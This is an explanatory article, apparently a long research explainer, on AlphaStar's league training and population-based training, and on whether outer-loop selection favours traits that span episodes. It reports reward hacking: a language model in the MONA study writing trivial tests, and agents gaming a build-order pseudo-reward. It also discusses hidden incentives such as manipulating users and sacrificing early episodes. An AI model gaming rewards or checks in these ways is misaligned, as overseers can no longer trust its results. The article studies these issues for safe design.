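# League training and population-based selection: do AlphaStar-style systems reward traits that help a lineage across episodes?

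## What are league training and population-based selection, and why ask about their horizon?

League training teaches a group of computer programs, called agents, to play a competitive game by having them play one another repeatedly. Each agent learns from its own matches, and saved copies of earlier agents stay in the group as opponents. Population-based selection periodically replaces the agents in a group that score badly with copies of those that score well. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has used both methods. Its best-known league produced AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a war game in which two players build bases and armies in real time. DeepMind presented the first public version in *AlphaStar* (24 January 2019) and the second in *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019), which accompanied a paper in the journal *Nature*.

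League training and population-based selection, which copies winners over losers, can be used separately. On top of ordinary learning, both use a slow process to determine which agents exist and whom they play. That process might favour traits that do nothing for an agent in its current match but later help the agent itself or the copies descended from it. Whether it does depends on some basic mechanics, which a single match can illustrate.

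### One match of StarCraft

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, scouts the opponent, builds an army, and loses when all of their buildings are gone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*) puts a typical match at about ten minutes, or tens of thousands of time-steps and thousands of actions. Each match is one episode, a self-contained run of the task after which the environment resets, so no bases or armies carry over to the next match.

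The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities for its next action. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights (139 million in training). The network takes in everything the agent has seen and done in the current match, but nothing from its earlier matches. It can also be given a summary of a human strategy to follow.

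Reward is the number that the training process hands out for how things went. Leaving aside some extra signals based on human play, AlphaStar receives it once, when the match ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. An action taken in the third minute therefore earns nothing at the time, and the learning rule has to connect it with the result. It does so through the return, the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode:

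G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a win 1,000 steps away adds only about 0.00004 to the return. Vinyals and colleagues used no discount, so the return from every step of a won match is +1.

The network then learns by gradients. It also learns to predict, at each moment, how the match will end. When things turn out better than predicted, the algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of the actions just taken, then adjusts all the weights to make those actions more likely in similar positions. If things turn out worse, it makes them less likely. Hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the strength of the push towards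 varied play, control this process but are not changed by it.

### Why self-play can go in circles

An agent that learns from matches needs opponents, and the easiest one to provide is the agent itself. In self-play, an agent trains against its own current version, so the opponent gets stronger as the learner does. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that a learner facing a fixed weak opponent soon wins almost every time, so small changes to its weights no longer alter the result and learning stops. An equally strong opponent prevents this because small changes can still affect who wins.

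But self-play assumes that an agent that beats its current version also beats all its past versions. This holds when a single rating f captures each player's strength, so that the result of v against w depends only on the difference f(v) − f(w). Such games are called transitive, and chess comes reasonably close. The standard counterexample is rock-paper-scissors. If an agent prefers rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next one scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, but after three steps training is back where it started. In *NeuPL* (2022), a paper on training populations of agents, self-play on this game cycled through the three options indefinitely.

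Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. StarCraft has some of both. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a lower bound on the size of the cyclic part, based on how much information the players can pass to each other through their moves before the result is settled. They put this at 36,000 bits or more for ten minutes of a game like StarCraft, which implies cycles of at least 2 to the power of 36,000 strategies, each beating the one before and the last losing to the first. Most of those strategies are poor ones that no sensible player would adopt, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles thin out as skill rises. They compare this shape to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip.

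The remedy is to train the learner against many opponents at once. Rock, paper and scissors each lose to one of the others, so an agent that must beat the whole set can't make progress by cycling among them and needs a more skilled strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised game with layers of skill. They showed that training keeps improving the learner if the group of opponents is large enough relative to the layer where training starts. An older method, fictitious self-play, applies the same idea by training the learner against a mixture of all its predecessors.

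Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with fictitious self-play on a cut-down version of the AlphaStar set-up. Plain self-play produced the higher-rated player, with 1,519 points against 1,143, but it also forgot more. Its win rate against whichever past version gave it most trouble averaged 46 per cent over training, compared with 69 per cent for fictitious self-play. Neither method was good enough alone, so the league includes agents that train only to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind's October account compares this to practising with friends whose job is to expose a player's flaws, not to win against everybody.

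### Two loops and a family tree

Training a group of agents has two levels. The inner loop updates each agent's weights by gradient learning from its own games. The slower outer loop compares agents and selects which to copy, change, freeze or reset.

The two loops can optimise different quantities. For example, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a team game with five-minute matches. Each agent had its own scheme for converting game points, such as those for capturing a flag, into reward. The inner loop maximised the discounted sum of that reward over one match. The outer loop selected only for winning. It tuned the reward schemes and the hyperparameters by replacing weak agents with altered copies of better ones.

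Copying gives agents ancestors. Suppose a population has four places, and at each round of selection the weakest agent takes over the weights and hyperparameters of the strongest:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D |
| After round 1 | A | B | C | B1, copied from B |
| After round 2 | B2, copied from B1 | B | C | B1 |
| After round 3 | B2 | B | B3, copied from B2 | B1 |

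The copies diverge because each continues training on its own matches, often with slightly different hyperparameters. A lineage is an agent and all the agents descended from it by copying and further training. B's lineage here is B, B1, B2 and B3. Lineages nest, so B1 has its own smaller lineage of B1, B2 and B3. By the third round, the lineages of A, C and D have died out.

Real runs look much the same. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this kind of selection as population-based training (PBT), includes the family trees of two populations, one playing Atari games and the other generating images. In each, every final agent descended from one initial agent. This had to happen eventually under the paper's copying rule, because copying can end a founder's line but can't start a new one. Still, several large branches coexisted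 for long stretches before one took over.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

The "horizon" of such a system, or how far ahead it looks, can refer to three different things, and these can have very different lengths in the same training run.

One is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent's behaviour is aimed within a match. An AlphaStar agent that builds extra workers now, with a smaller army as a result, to gain an advantage five minutes later has a planning horizon of at least five minutes. This horizon is a property of the trained policy, and researchers can find it by studying how the agent plays.

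The credit horizon is the period over which the inner loop's learning rule connects an action with later reward. We can determine it from the algorithm. With γ = 0, it is a single step. In AlphaStar, it extends only to the end of the match because the return includes no reward from the next one.

The selection horizon is the stretch of training over which the outer loop compares agents. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of the 2017 PBT paper, an agent trained for between one million and ten million steps before it again became eligible for replacement. That interval can contain many episodes, so what an agent does in the early ones can affect its score at the next comparison.

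A short credit horizon does not guarantee a short planning horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example in *MONA* of language models, which learn by predicting one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A long selection horizon also does not make an agent plan far ahead. An outer loop can keep an agent whose habits happen to be useful a thousand matches later, even if the agent does not represent those matches at all.

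### Why the length matters

Some designers want learners to be myopic, meaning that the update rule gives no credit for effects beyond a set point, such as the current step or the current episode. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make the case with a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away helps only with later predictions, so a learner that gets credit only for the present prediction has no incentive to do it. The designer gets this protection without having to list every form of manipulation in advance. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the set-up contains a way to score higher that the learning algorithm does not learn to use.

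Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. When the researchers instead trained each step on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later, the model stopped rigging the tests. An agent trained this way will also miss good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. In a game league, the natural cut-off is the end of the match. An agent like AlphaStar needs to plan ahead within a match, but ideally it would be indifferent to what happens afterwards.

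An outer loop could undo that indifference without changing the reward. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A learner that credits only the current episode will learn to press, because pressing always adds 1 to that episode's return. If an outer loop compares agents by their totals over 100 episodes, an agent that presses every time scores −890 (100 gained, 990 lost), while one that never presses scores 0. The outer loop then replaces the agents that press with copies of the one that doesn't, even though the inner loop still pushes each agent towards pressing.

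In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that the unit designers call an episode may be shorter than the span over which training puts pressure on behaviour. Many people expect trained agents to ignore whatever follows the episode because, as the forum post *Non-myopia stories* puts it, nothing after it brings reward, but this reasoning can fail if the training pressure extends further. Carlsmith imagines a StarCraft population in which 1,000 agents play and learn from 100 games each, and the designers keep whichever does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the final one, selection would favour doing so. Krueger and colleagues observed this type of effect in toy problems when they added population-based training (PBT) to a myopic learner. Carlsmith also notes that an outer selection loop may influence agents far more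 weakly than gradient learning does, and in a StarCraft league it is not obvious what an agent could do in one match that would help it in the next.

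## How does AlphaStar's league work, and what is each agent rewarded for?

The league behind the October 2019 AlphaStar had twelve learning agents, four for each of StarCraft II's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). Each race had one main agent, which trained to beat the whole league; one main exploiter, which trained only to beat the main agents; and two league exploiters, which searched for strategies that the whole league failed to beat. The twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days. During that time, the system saved almost 900 copies of them as frozen players, which no longer learned but stayed in the league as opponents.

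Vinyals and colleagues first trained one imitation network per race to predict what human players did in 971,000 recorded matches, then refined each network on 16,000 wins by very strong players. The resulting agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players. All twelve learners in the league started with the weights of their race's imitation network, known as the supervised weights, and most exploiters were reset to these weights many times.

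### Who plays whom, and when copies freeze

A central program, the coordinator, arranged matches, kept an estimate of every agent's win rate against every other, and reset exploiters. It followed these rules:

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their frozen copies | All frozen players |
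| A frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating all players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to supervised weights | Never | After every frozen copy | 25% chance after every frozen copy |

A step is one decision by an agent. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion about 22. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes Tencent's attempt to build a similar league with far less computing power, makes much the same conversion. It puts the main exploiters' resets about 24 hours apart and the league exploiters' about two days apart, since a one-in-four chance of resetting takes four tries on average. If every learner had always run to its time limit, the league would have gained about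 1,000 frozen players in 44 days. The real figure was a little lower, which suggests that exploiters seldom reached the 70 per cent mark early.

The main agents' 35 per cent share of matches is self-play in a loose sense, because a Terran main agent can also meet the current Protoss and Zerg main agents. The 15 per cent share, which guards against forgetting, is played against past main players that the agent can no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If no opponent of either kind is hard for the agent to beat, the coordinator uses those matches for self-play.

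Main exploiters have a harder start because each reset returns them to a policy that imitates human play, while the main agents they face may have trained for weeks. They would lose nearly every match and learn little, so when an exploiter's chance of winning is below 20 per cent, the coordinator can match it against older copies of the main agents instead. The resets are meant to add variety, since an exploiter that starts afresh may quickly find a specialist strategy that beats the main agents, even if many other players could beat that strategy.

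Suppose a Protoss main exploiter learns to win by building cannons next to the enemy base in the first minutes. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of its games, the coordinator freezes a copy and resets the learner. Because the main agents lose to the frozen copy, they play it often and learn to defend. As their win rates against it rise, those matches become rare. If a main agent later forgets the defence, its win rate drops and the matches become frequent again.

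The frozen copy matters because it keeps an agent from learning from matches arranged for another agent. A forum post by a programmer who was rebuilding the league, *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, describes each match as training only the agent for which the coordinator arranged it. When the programmer let the main agent learn from the exploiter's matches as well, much of its experience came from playing a weak exploiter. The main agent drifted towards tricks that worked against that exploiter but left the main agent vulnerable to better opponents. This is one person's experience with a different game, but it fits the published design, in which every learner has its own set of 16,000 simultaneous matches.

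None of these rules copies one learner's weights into another, which matters for whether the league selects lineages at all.

### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all past players. After a few weeks, most of those players are so weak that the learner beats them almost every time, and the matches teach it nothing. Vinyals and colleagues therefore drew frozen opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), in which the probability of meeting an opponent depends on the learner's win rate against it. Let x_B be the estimated probability that learner A beats opponent B. Then

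P(A meets B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x)

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. The function f sets the priorities, and the league used two versions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The default weighting for choosing opponents, f_hard, gives more weight to opponents that beat the learner more often. It is zero for an opponent that the learner always beats, so those matches stop. The other weighting, f_var, peaks at a win rate of one half, so it gives the most weight to opponents of about the learner's strength. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f_var.

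The exponent p controls how sharply f_hard concentrates on the hardest opponents. The paper's formula leaves its value open, but DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation, squares 1 − x for main agents and league exploiters. Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and beats them with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The squares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by that total gives the share of matches:

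| Learner's win rate | Even draw | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The shares change as the learner improves. If it raises its win rate against the hardest opponent from 0.2 to 0.8, that opponent's share under the squared rule falls from 71 to 13 per cent, and the evenly matched opponent's share rises to 83 per cent. A smaller exponent spreads matches more evenly across opponents. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses an exponent of one half, which would give shares of 16, 37 and 47 per cent in the original example. It also applies PFSP only to past copies of a single agent and spends 80 per cent of matches on ordinary self-play.

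Drawing opponents evenly trains an agent to do well on average, while f_hard pushes it towards doing well against its worst opponent. With 900 frozen players, an even draw would give a newly found exploit about one match in 900, and an agent could ignore it and lose almost nothing. The two aims can also favour different agents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which used league self-play for the card game Exploding Kittens, found that the agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. Some agents beat weak opponents by wide margins, and others narrowly beat everyone.

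### What earns reward

Every learner in the league receives an undiscounted reward at the end of each match: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types of learner differ only in which opponents they face, when copies of them are frozen, and how likely they are to reset.

The main agents are also sometimes given a summary of a strategy from a human match and earn extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings in order and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the match. The pseudo-reward for the build order depends on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one build order into the other. The pseudo-reward for the rest depends on the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ between the two records. Each kind of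 pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25 per cent. According to Han and colleagues, only AlphaStar's main agents used these summaries, so the exploiters were free to choose any strategy.

All the agents also receive a penalty when their action probabilities move away from those of the supervised network. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small term, common in reinforcement learning, rewards randomness in choosing actions. All of these terms concern the match in progress, and none rewards an agent for its rating, the number of frozen copies it leaves, or what happens in a later match.

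It is common to think of league agents as rewarded relative to other copies, and in one sense they are, because a win is always a win against somebody. But the comparison comes entirely from the choice of opponents. An agent's average win-loss reward is

J(A) = Σ P(A meets B) × (P[A beats B] − P[A loses to B])

with the sum running over its opponents. Take the learner with win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and leave out draws. Its average reward is +0.07 if it meets the three equally often and −0.42 under the squared rule. Its skill and the reward for each result are the same in both cases. What changes is which improvements count. Ten extra percentage points against the hardest opponent raise the average win rate by about 7 points under the squared rule and by about 3 under an even draw, before the shares adjust. The gradient update takes the draw of opponents as given and gives the agent no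 credit for changing whom it will meet next.

The same reward can therefore train very different agents. A main agent with a serious weakness against one strategy keeps losing to the frozen players that use that strategy, but a main exploiter can have many such weaknesses and still score well, as long as the main agents don't exploit them.

DeepMind included the exploiters to make the main agents stronger, but the exploiters get no reward for doing so. Suppose a main exploiter wins 75 per cent of its matches against the main agents, for an average reward of +0.5. If the main agents then learn a defence and its win rate drops to 40 per cent, its average reward falls to −0.2, even though it has done what the designers wanted. The main agents benefit only because the coordinator freezes the exploiter and keeps choosing it as an opponent. The exploiter also does not learn to hold back to keep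 the main agents from fixing a weakness, because its update credits each action only with the result of the current match.

### How much the exploiters helped

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps, or a little over two days at the full league's speed. Unless an experiment called for something else, the league had only main agents, which split their matches evenly between self-play and PFSP. The researchers then added the exploiters one type at a time:

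| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Elo is a rating of playing strength estimated from match results. Relative population performance compares whole leagues when each uses the mix of its players that is hardest to exploit. Adding exploiters improved both measures, but relative population performance rose much more. Some of that is expected, because exploiters are part of the league and give it more strategies to use. The Elo figures are better evidence that the main agents improved, but the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full 44-day run, which favoured agents that had practised against that kind of player. The researchers tested league exploiters only in leagues that also had main exploiters, so the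 results don't show what league exploiters would do alone.

The choice of training matches had a clearer effect on forgetting. Plain self-play produced a strong agent, with an Elo of 1,519, but the agent forgot more, winning only 46 per cent of games against its most difficult past version. PFSP alone raised that win rate to 70 per cent but lowered the Elo to 1,273. Mixing the two gave an Elo of 1,540 and a win rate of 71 per cent, so it reduced forgetting without weakening the agent.

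Human data made a larger difference than any of this. Without it, the main agent reached an Elo of 149, below the game's built-in elite bot at 603. Starting from the supervised weights raised it to 1,020, adding the penalty for leaving human play raised it to 1,400, and then adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. The league improved agents that already had a broad range of human strategies, and these experiments don't suggest it could have found that range by itself.

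In the full run, the main agents, unlike the exploiters, mostly improved steadily, with newer versions consistently beating older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles across the league that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which the researchers took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

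A less flattering explanation is that the exploiters had become too weak to find the remaining weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, re-implemented AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually became less effective. Their version ran for only ten days, on one map with one race, so it can't establish what happened in the original. But they also point to AlphaStar's published matches against people, in which Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with cannons built near the opponent's base. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 per cent of players on the official ladder, but it played there anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that those matches do not directly measure how well it would perform against opponents who could study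 it.

More recent work also found weaknesses in league-trained agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents trained by several methods and trained a new exploiter against each until it stopped improving. League training made agents harder to exploit than the single-player agent that training started from. But the new exploiters learned to beat all of the agents, with a success rate of about 94 per cent against the league-trained one. This is a severe test because frozen agents can't adapt, but it shows how much an agent's apparent robustness depends on the quality of the exploiters it has faced.

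### How later systems changed the exploiters

Han and colleagues had trouble with weak exploiters early on. Their computers processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. When they copied AlphaStar's league faithfully, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

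To give exploiters a better start, Han and colleagues trained six versions of the supervised network on human matches that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for agents called specific exploiters. Another remedy was to start exploiters from earlier ones. An evolutionary exploiter resets to the past evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent. In trials, this could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies to the league in quick succession, which disrupted the main agent's learning. A gentler version, the adaptive evolutionary exploiter, resets to one that wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its matches against the main agent, preferring the one closest to 50. If there isn't one, it returns to its supervised starting point. Either kind of inheritance lets a line of exploiters continue through many resets.

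The main 57-day run added specific exploiters and adaptive evolutionary exploiters to AlphaStar's original agent types. The resulting agents won 35 of 36 matches against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters, but they were not restricted to a camera view as AlphaStar was.

Huang and colleagues assigned strategies to two kinds of exploiter. The exploitative exploiter resets to the latest main agent's weights and practises a single strategy that already works well for the main agent, looking for small improvements in execution. The explorative exploiter starts from the supervised weights and practises a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. Both earn extra reward for following the assigned strategy. Agents could easily game the ordinary distance-based reward by producing the common units on the list and skipping the critical ones, so the researchers rewarded explorative exploiters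 for each correct item only up to the first mistake.

After ten days with equal computing power, the new system's main agent won 44 per cent of its matches against its most difficult opponent from either league, compared with 1 per cent for the re-implemented AlphaStar. The exploiters were not the only reason for the difference, because the new agents could also predict what their opponents were building and earned reward for scouting. In a separate five-day comparison without those additions, goal-directed exploiters made the main agent more robust than exploiters with randomly chosen strategies did. Three professionals each played 20 matches against an agent trained for 50 days. The agent led at first, lost ground as they learned its habits, and finished with two 10–10 draws and one 12–8 win.

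Both of these systems kept the win-loss reward at the centre and changed mainly where exploiters start and what they practise. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, changed the reward itself. In their system, the main agent has a function Q that estimates how much future reward each of its possible actions will bring. After every action, the exploiter receives

R = r − αγ max Q

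where r is the ordinary reward, γ the discount factor and max Q the main agent's estimate for its best available reply. The constant α keeps the new term small. The exploiter thus learns straight away when it has put the main agent in a position that the main agent itself rates as bad, instead of waiting for the result. The extra term disappears when the match ends, and the main agents keep the plain win-loss reward.

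Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game, using a league without league exploiters. In each of three 24-hour runs, it produced 11 exploiters that beat their target in at least 85 per cent of duels. Two other designs, which rewarded exploiters for landing hits or for avoiding them, produced nine in their best runs, and ordinary exploiter training produced fewer. The best main agent from the new league won 80 per cent of its duels against the best one trained with ordinary exploiters. The new reward gives exploiters more information about how to hurt the main agent now, but it still doesn't measure whether the main agent becomes stronger as a result.

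### Leagues and language models

Researchers still use parts of the league design to train game-playing agents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a fixed-size league with Elo ratings, a set of hand-made flawed players, and frozen copies of the agent itself. The flawed players teach the agent to take advantage of other players' mistakes, which is almost the opposite of the purpose of AlphaStar's exploiters, which teach an agent to correct its own.

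Researchers have also applied self-play to language models, often replacing the league with a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a family of such methods that differ in how they reward each role. A designer can therefore write the Challenger's purpose into its reward, which AlphaStar's designers did not do for their exploiters. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model plays both roles, acting as the Challenger when given a special prompt. This avoids the extra memory and the risk of unstable learning that come with training a separate adversary.

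Some methods use a judgement of quality instead of a match result. *RSPO* (2025) treats language model training as a game between two models. Each model's payoff is the probability that a preference model, trained to predict which answer people would choose, favours its response over the other's. As in StarCraft, the payoff depends on the opponent, so the same response can earn a higher payoff against a weak model than against a strong one.

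Other systems also keep a growing set of strategies but use a language model to write them. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes game-playing programs over 20 rounds, each time responding to the current mixture of strategies. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) uses plain language instead of code. It gives a model a summary of an opponent's past policies and asks for a new policy that beats that opponent. The populations in these systems consist of programs or written instructions, and a new member can build on an old one without copying network weights.

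## How does population-based training select lineages, and did AlphaStar use it?

Population-based training (PBT) began as a way to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which strongly affect results in deep learning and whose best values aren't known in advance. Researchers can test many settings in parallel, which wastes computing power on poor runs, or one after another, which takes many times as long. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues proposed starting many runs at once and replacing the weaker ones, during training, with altered copies of the stronger ones. Because the copies include the weights, each one continues an existing agent's lineage, and the copying rule determines which lineages grow. DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents this way. The published design of the October 2019 AlphaStar league does not replace weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, although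 the league is often mentioned alongside PBT.

### Train, evaluate, copy, mutate

Each agent in a PBT population has weights, hyperparameters and a current score. It goes through four operations again and again:

1. Train: gradient learning updates the weights, using the agent's current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: the program computes the agent's score. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, this came from the rewards in its last ten training episodes.
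3. Copy: once the agent has trained for long enough since its last turn, the program compares it with others. If it does badly, it takes over a better agent's weights and hyperparameters.
4. Mutate: an agent that has just copied another makes small random changes to its new hyperparameters, then returns to training.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit" and the mutation step "explore". This use of "exploit" is unrelated to AlphaStar's exploiters. Only agents that copy another agent mutate, so a successful parent keeps its own settings while its copy's settings change. The method needs no central program because each agent writes its score and a saved copy of itself to shared storage, where the others can read them. Agents come up for replacement at different times.

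The 2017 paper gives two copying rules for reinforcement learning. Under the first, an agent picks another at random and compares their last ten episode rewards with Welch's t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the scatter in the data. The agent copies the other if the other's average is higher and the difference passes the test. Suppose each agent's rewards typically vary by 30 points around their average. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, a lead of 20 points over ten episodes would not lead to copying, but a lead of 40 would. The test makes an agent less likely to be replaced by a copy of one that was merely lucky.

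The second rule, truncation selection, ranks the whole population. An agent in the bottom 20 per cent copies one chosen at random from the top 20 per cent. The largest Atari population had 80 agents, so the bottom 16 copied from the top 16. If all 80 went through this step at once, each of the top 16 would gain one copy on average, the middle 48 would gain none, and the bottom 16 would be replaced. An agent's fitness is its expected number of copies after the round, including itself, which is 2, 1 or 0 for these three groups. The top 16 all have the same fitness however far apart their scores are, while the seventeenth agent has half as much even if it scores only one point less than the sixteenth.

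A lineage can grow quickly under this rule. If all its members stay at the top, it doubles each round until it fills the 16 leading places, then gains 16 members a round, going from one agent to all 80 in eight rounds on average. The Atari agents each trained for 250 million steps, with one million to ten million steps between rounds. That allows 25 to 250 rounds, so one lineage had ample time to take over.

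Mutation usually multiplies each hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008. An alternative version sometimes draws a new value from the original range instead. These small changes compound along a line of descent, so ten increases in a row multiply a setting by about six, and ten decreases cut it to about a tenth. The interval between turns has to be long enough for gradient learning to make a real difference, or the comparison would be a poor test of the new settings. Jaderberg and colleagues used much shorter intervals outside reinforcement learning, with 2,000 steps for machine translation and 5,000 for image generation.

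The score that decides copying can differ from the quantity that gradient learning improves. The 2017 paper has a toy example with two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, in place of a network's weights. The aim is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

which is highest, at 1.2, when both numbers are zero. Gradient learning has no access to Q and works on a substitute:

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

The hyperparameters are h₀ and h₁. Two learners start with θ₀ and θ₁ both at 0.9. One has h = (1, 0) and shrinks only θ₀, while the other has h = (0, 1) and shrinks only θ₁. If they train separately, each finishes with one number still at 0.9 and a score of about 0.4. Jaderberg and colleagues then let the weaker learner copy the better one's solution every four steps and slightly change its direction of learning. Selection on Q led the pair to the true maximum, a goal that neither learner's training signal contained,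 and most of the improvement came from the copying.

### What a copy inherits

An agent's weights hold everything it has learned, including bad habits and lucky discoveries, and PBT copies all of it to the new agent. Genes don't pass on what a parent has learned, so Jaderberg and colleagues compare PBT to "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. If PBT copied only hyperparameters such as the learning rate, a useful habit would be lost when its agent was replaced, unless those hyperparameters made other agents likely to learn it too. Because PBT also copies the weights, selection can spread habits that the hyperparameters don't describe.

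Jaderberg and colleagues saw a simple form of this in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. When one agent got lucky while exploring, copying soon spread what it had learned through the population.

They also separated the two parts of the inheritance. On four DeepMind Lab tasks, they trained populations of 20 agents in which weak agents took over only the hyperparameters of stronger ones, only the weights, or both. For comparison, they ran 20 agents with random settings and no copying. Averaging their published scores over the four tasks gives:

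| What a weak agent takes over | Average score | Tasks on which this beat no copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | – |
| Hyperparameters only, then mutates them | 43 | 1 of 4 |
| Weights only, with no mutation | 55 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, then mutates the hyperparameters | 68 | 4 of 4 |

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from copying weights and hyperparameters together, and the scores support this. They also report some gain from copying weights alone, but it appears in only two of the four tasks and disappears in the average. Copying hyperparameters alone did worst, perhaps because settings that suit one agent's weights at a given stage of training do not suit another's. Four tasks are too few to show how large each effect is in general.

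A second experiment supports the same conclusion. It compared full PBT with a run that used PBT's final hyperparameters throughout training. Full PBT did better because the best settings changed as the agents learned. In machine translation, for instance, the learning rate in the surviving line started low, rose about a thousandfold, and then gradually fell, much like the schedule that experts had worked out by hand. The weights of the last agent in such a line reflect the whole sequence of settings, although the agent keeps only the final ones.

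In each of the two published family trees of whole training runs, every final agent descends from a single founder. This is weak evidence of the founder's quality, because even completely random copying would eventually have left only one founder's line. The scores along the branches are more informative. In the image-generation population, almost every agent scored better than its parent, but in the Atari population, some agents scored far below their parents even late in training. An inherited skill can therefore be lost through an unlucky mutation or unstable learning, and the copying rule then tends to remove the agent that lost it.

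Selection also needs enough different agents to choose from. With only ten agents, PBT scored lower than random search on two of the four Atari games, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man. With 20 or more, it scored higher on all four, and with 80 its lead on Ms. Pac-Man had grown, with 9,001 points to random search's 6,506. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weak results of small populations to a lack of diversity, which leaves a greedy method like PBT stuck with whatever looked best early on. In the larger experiments, PBT raised average performance from 93 to 106 per cent of the human level in DeepMind Lab and from 147 to 181 per cent in Atari.

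### Capture the Flag: learning from points, copying by wins

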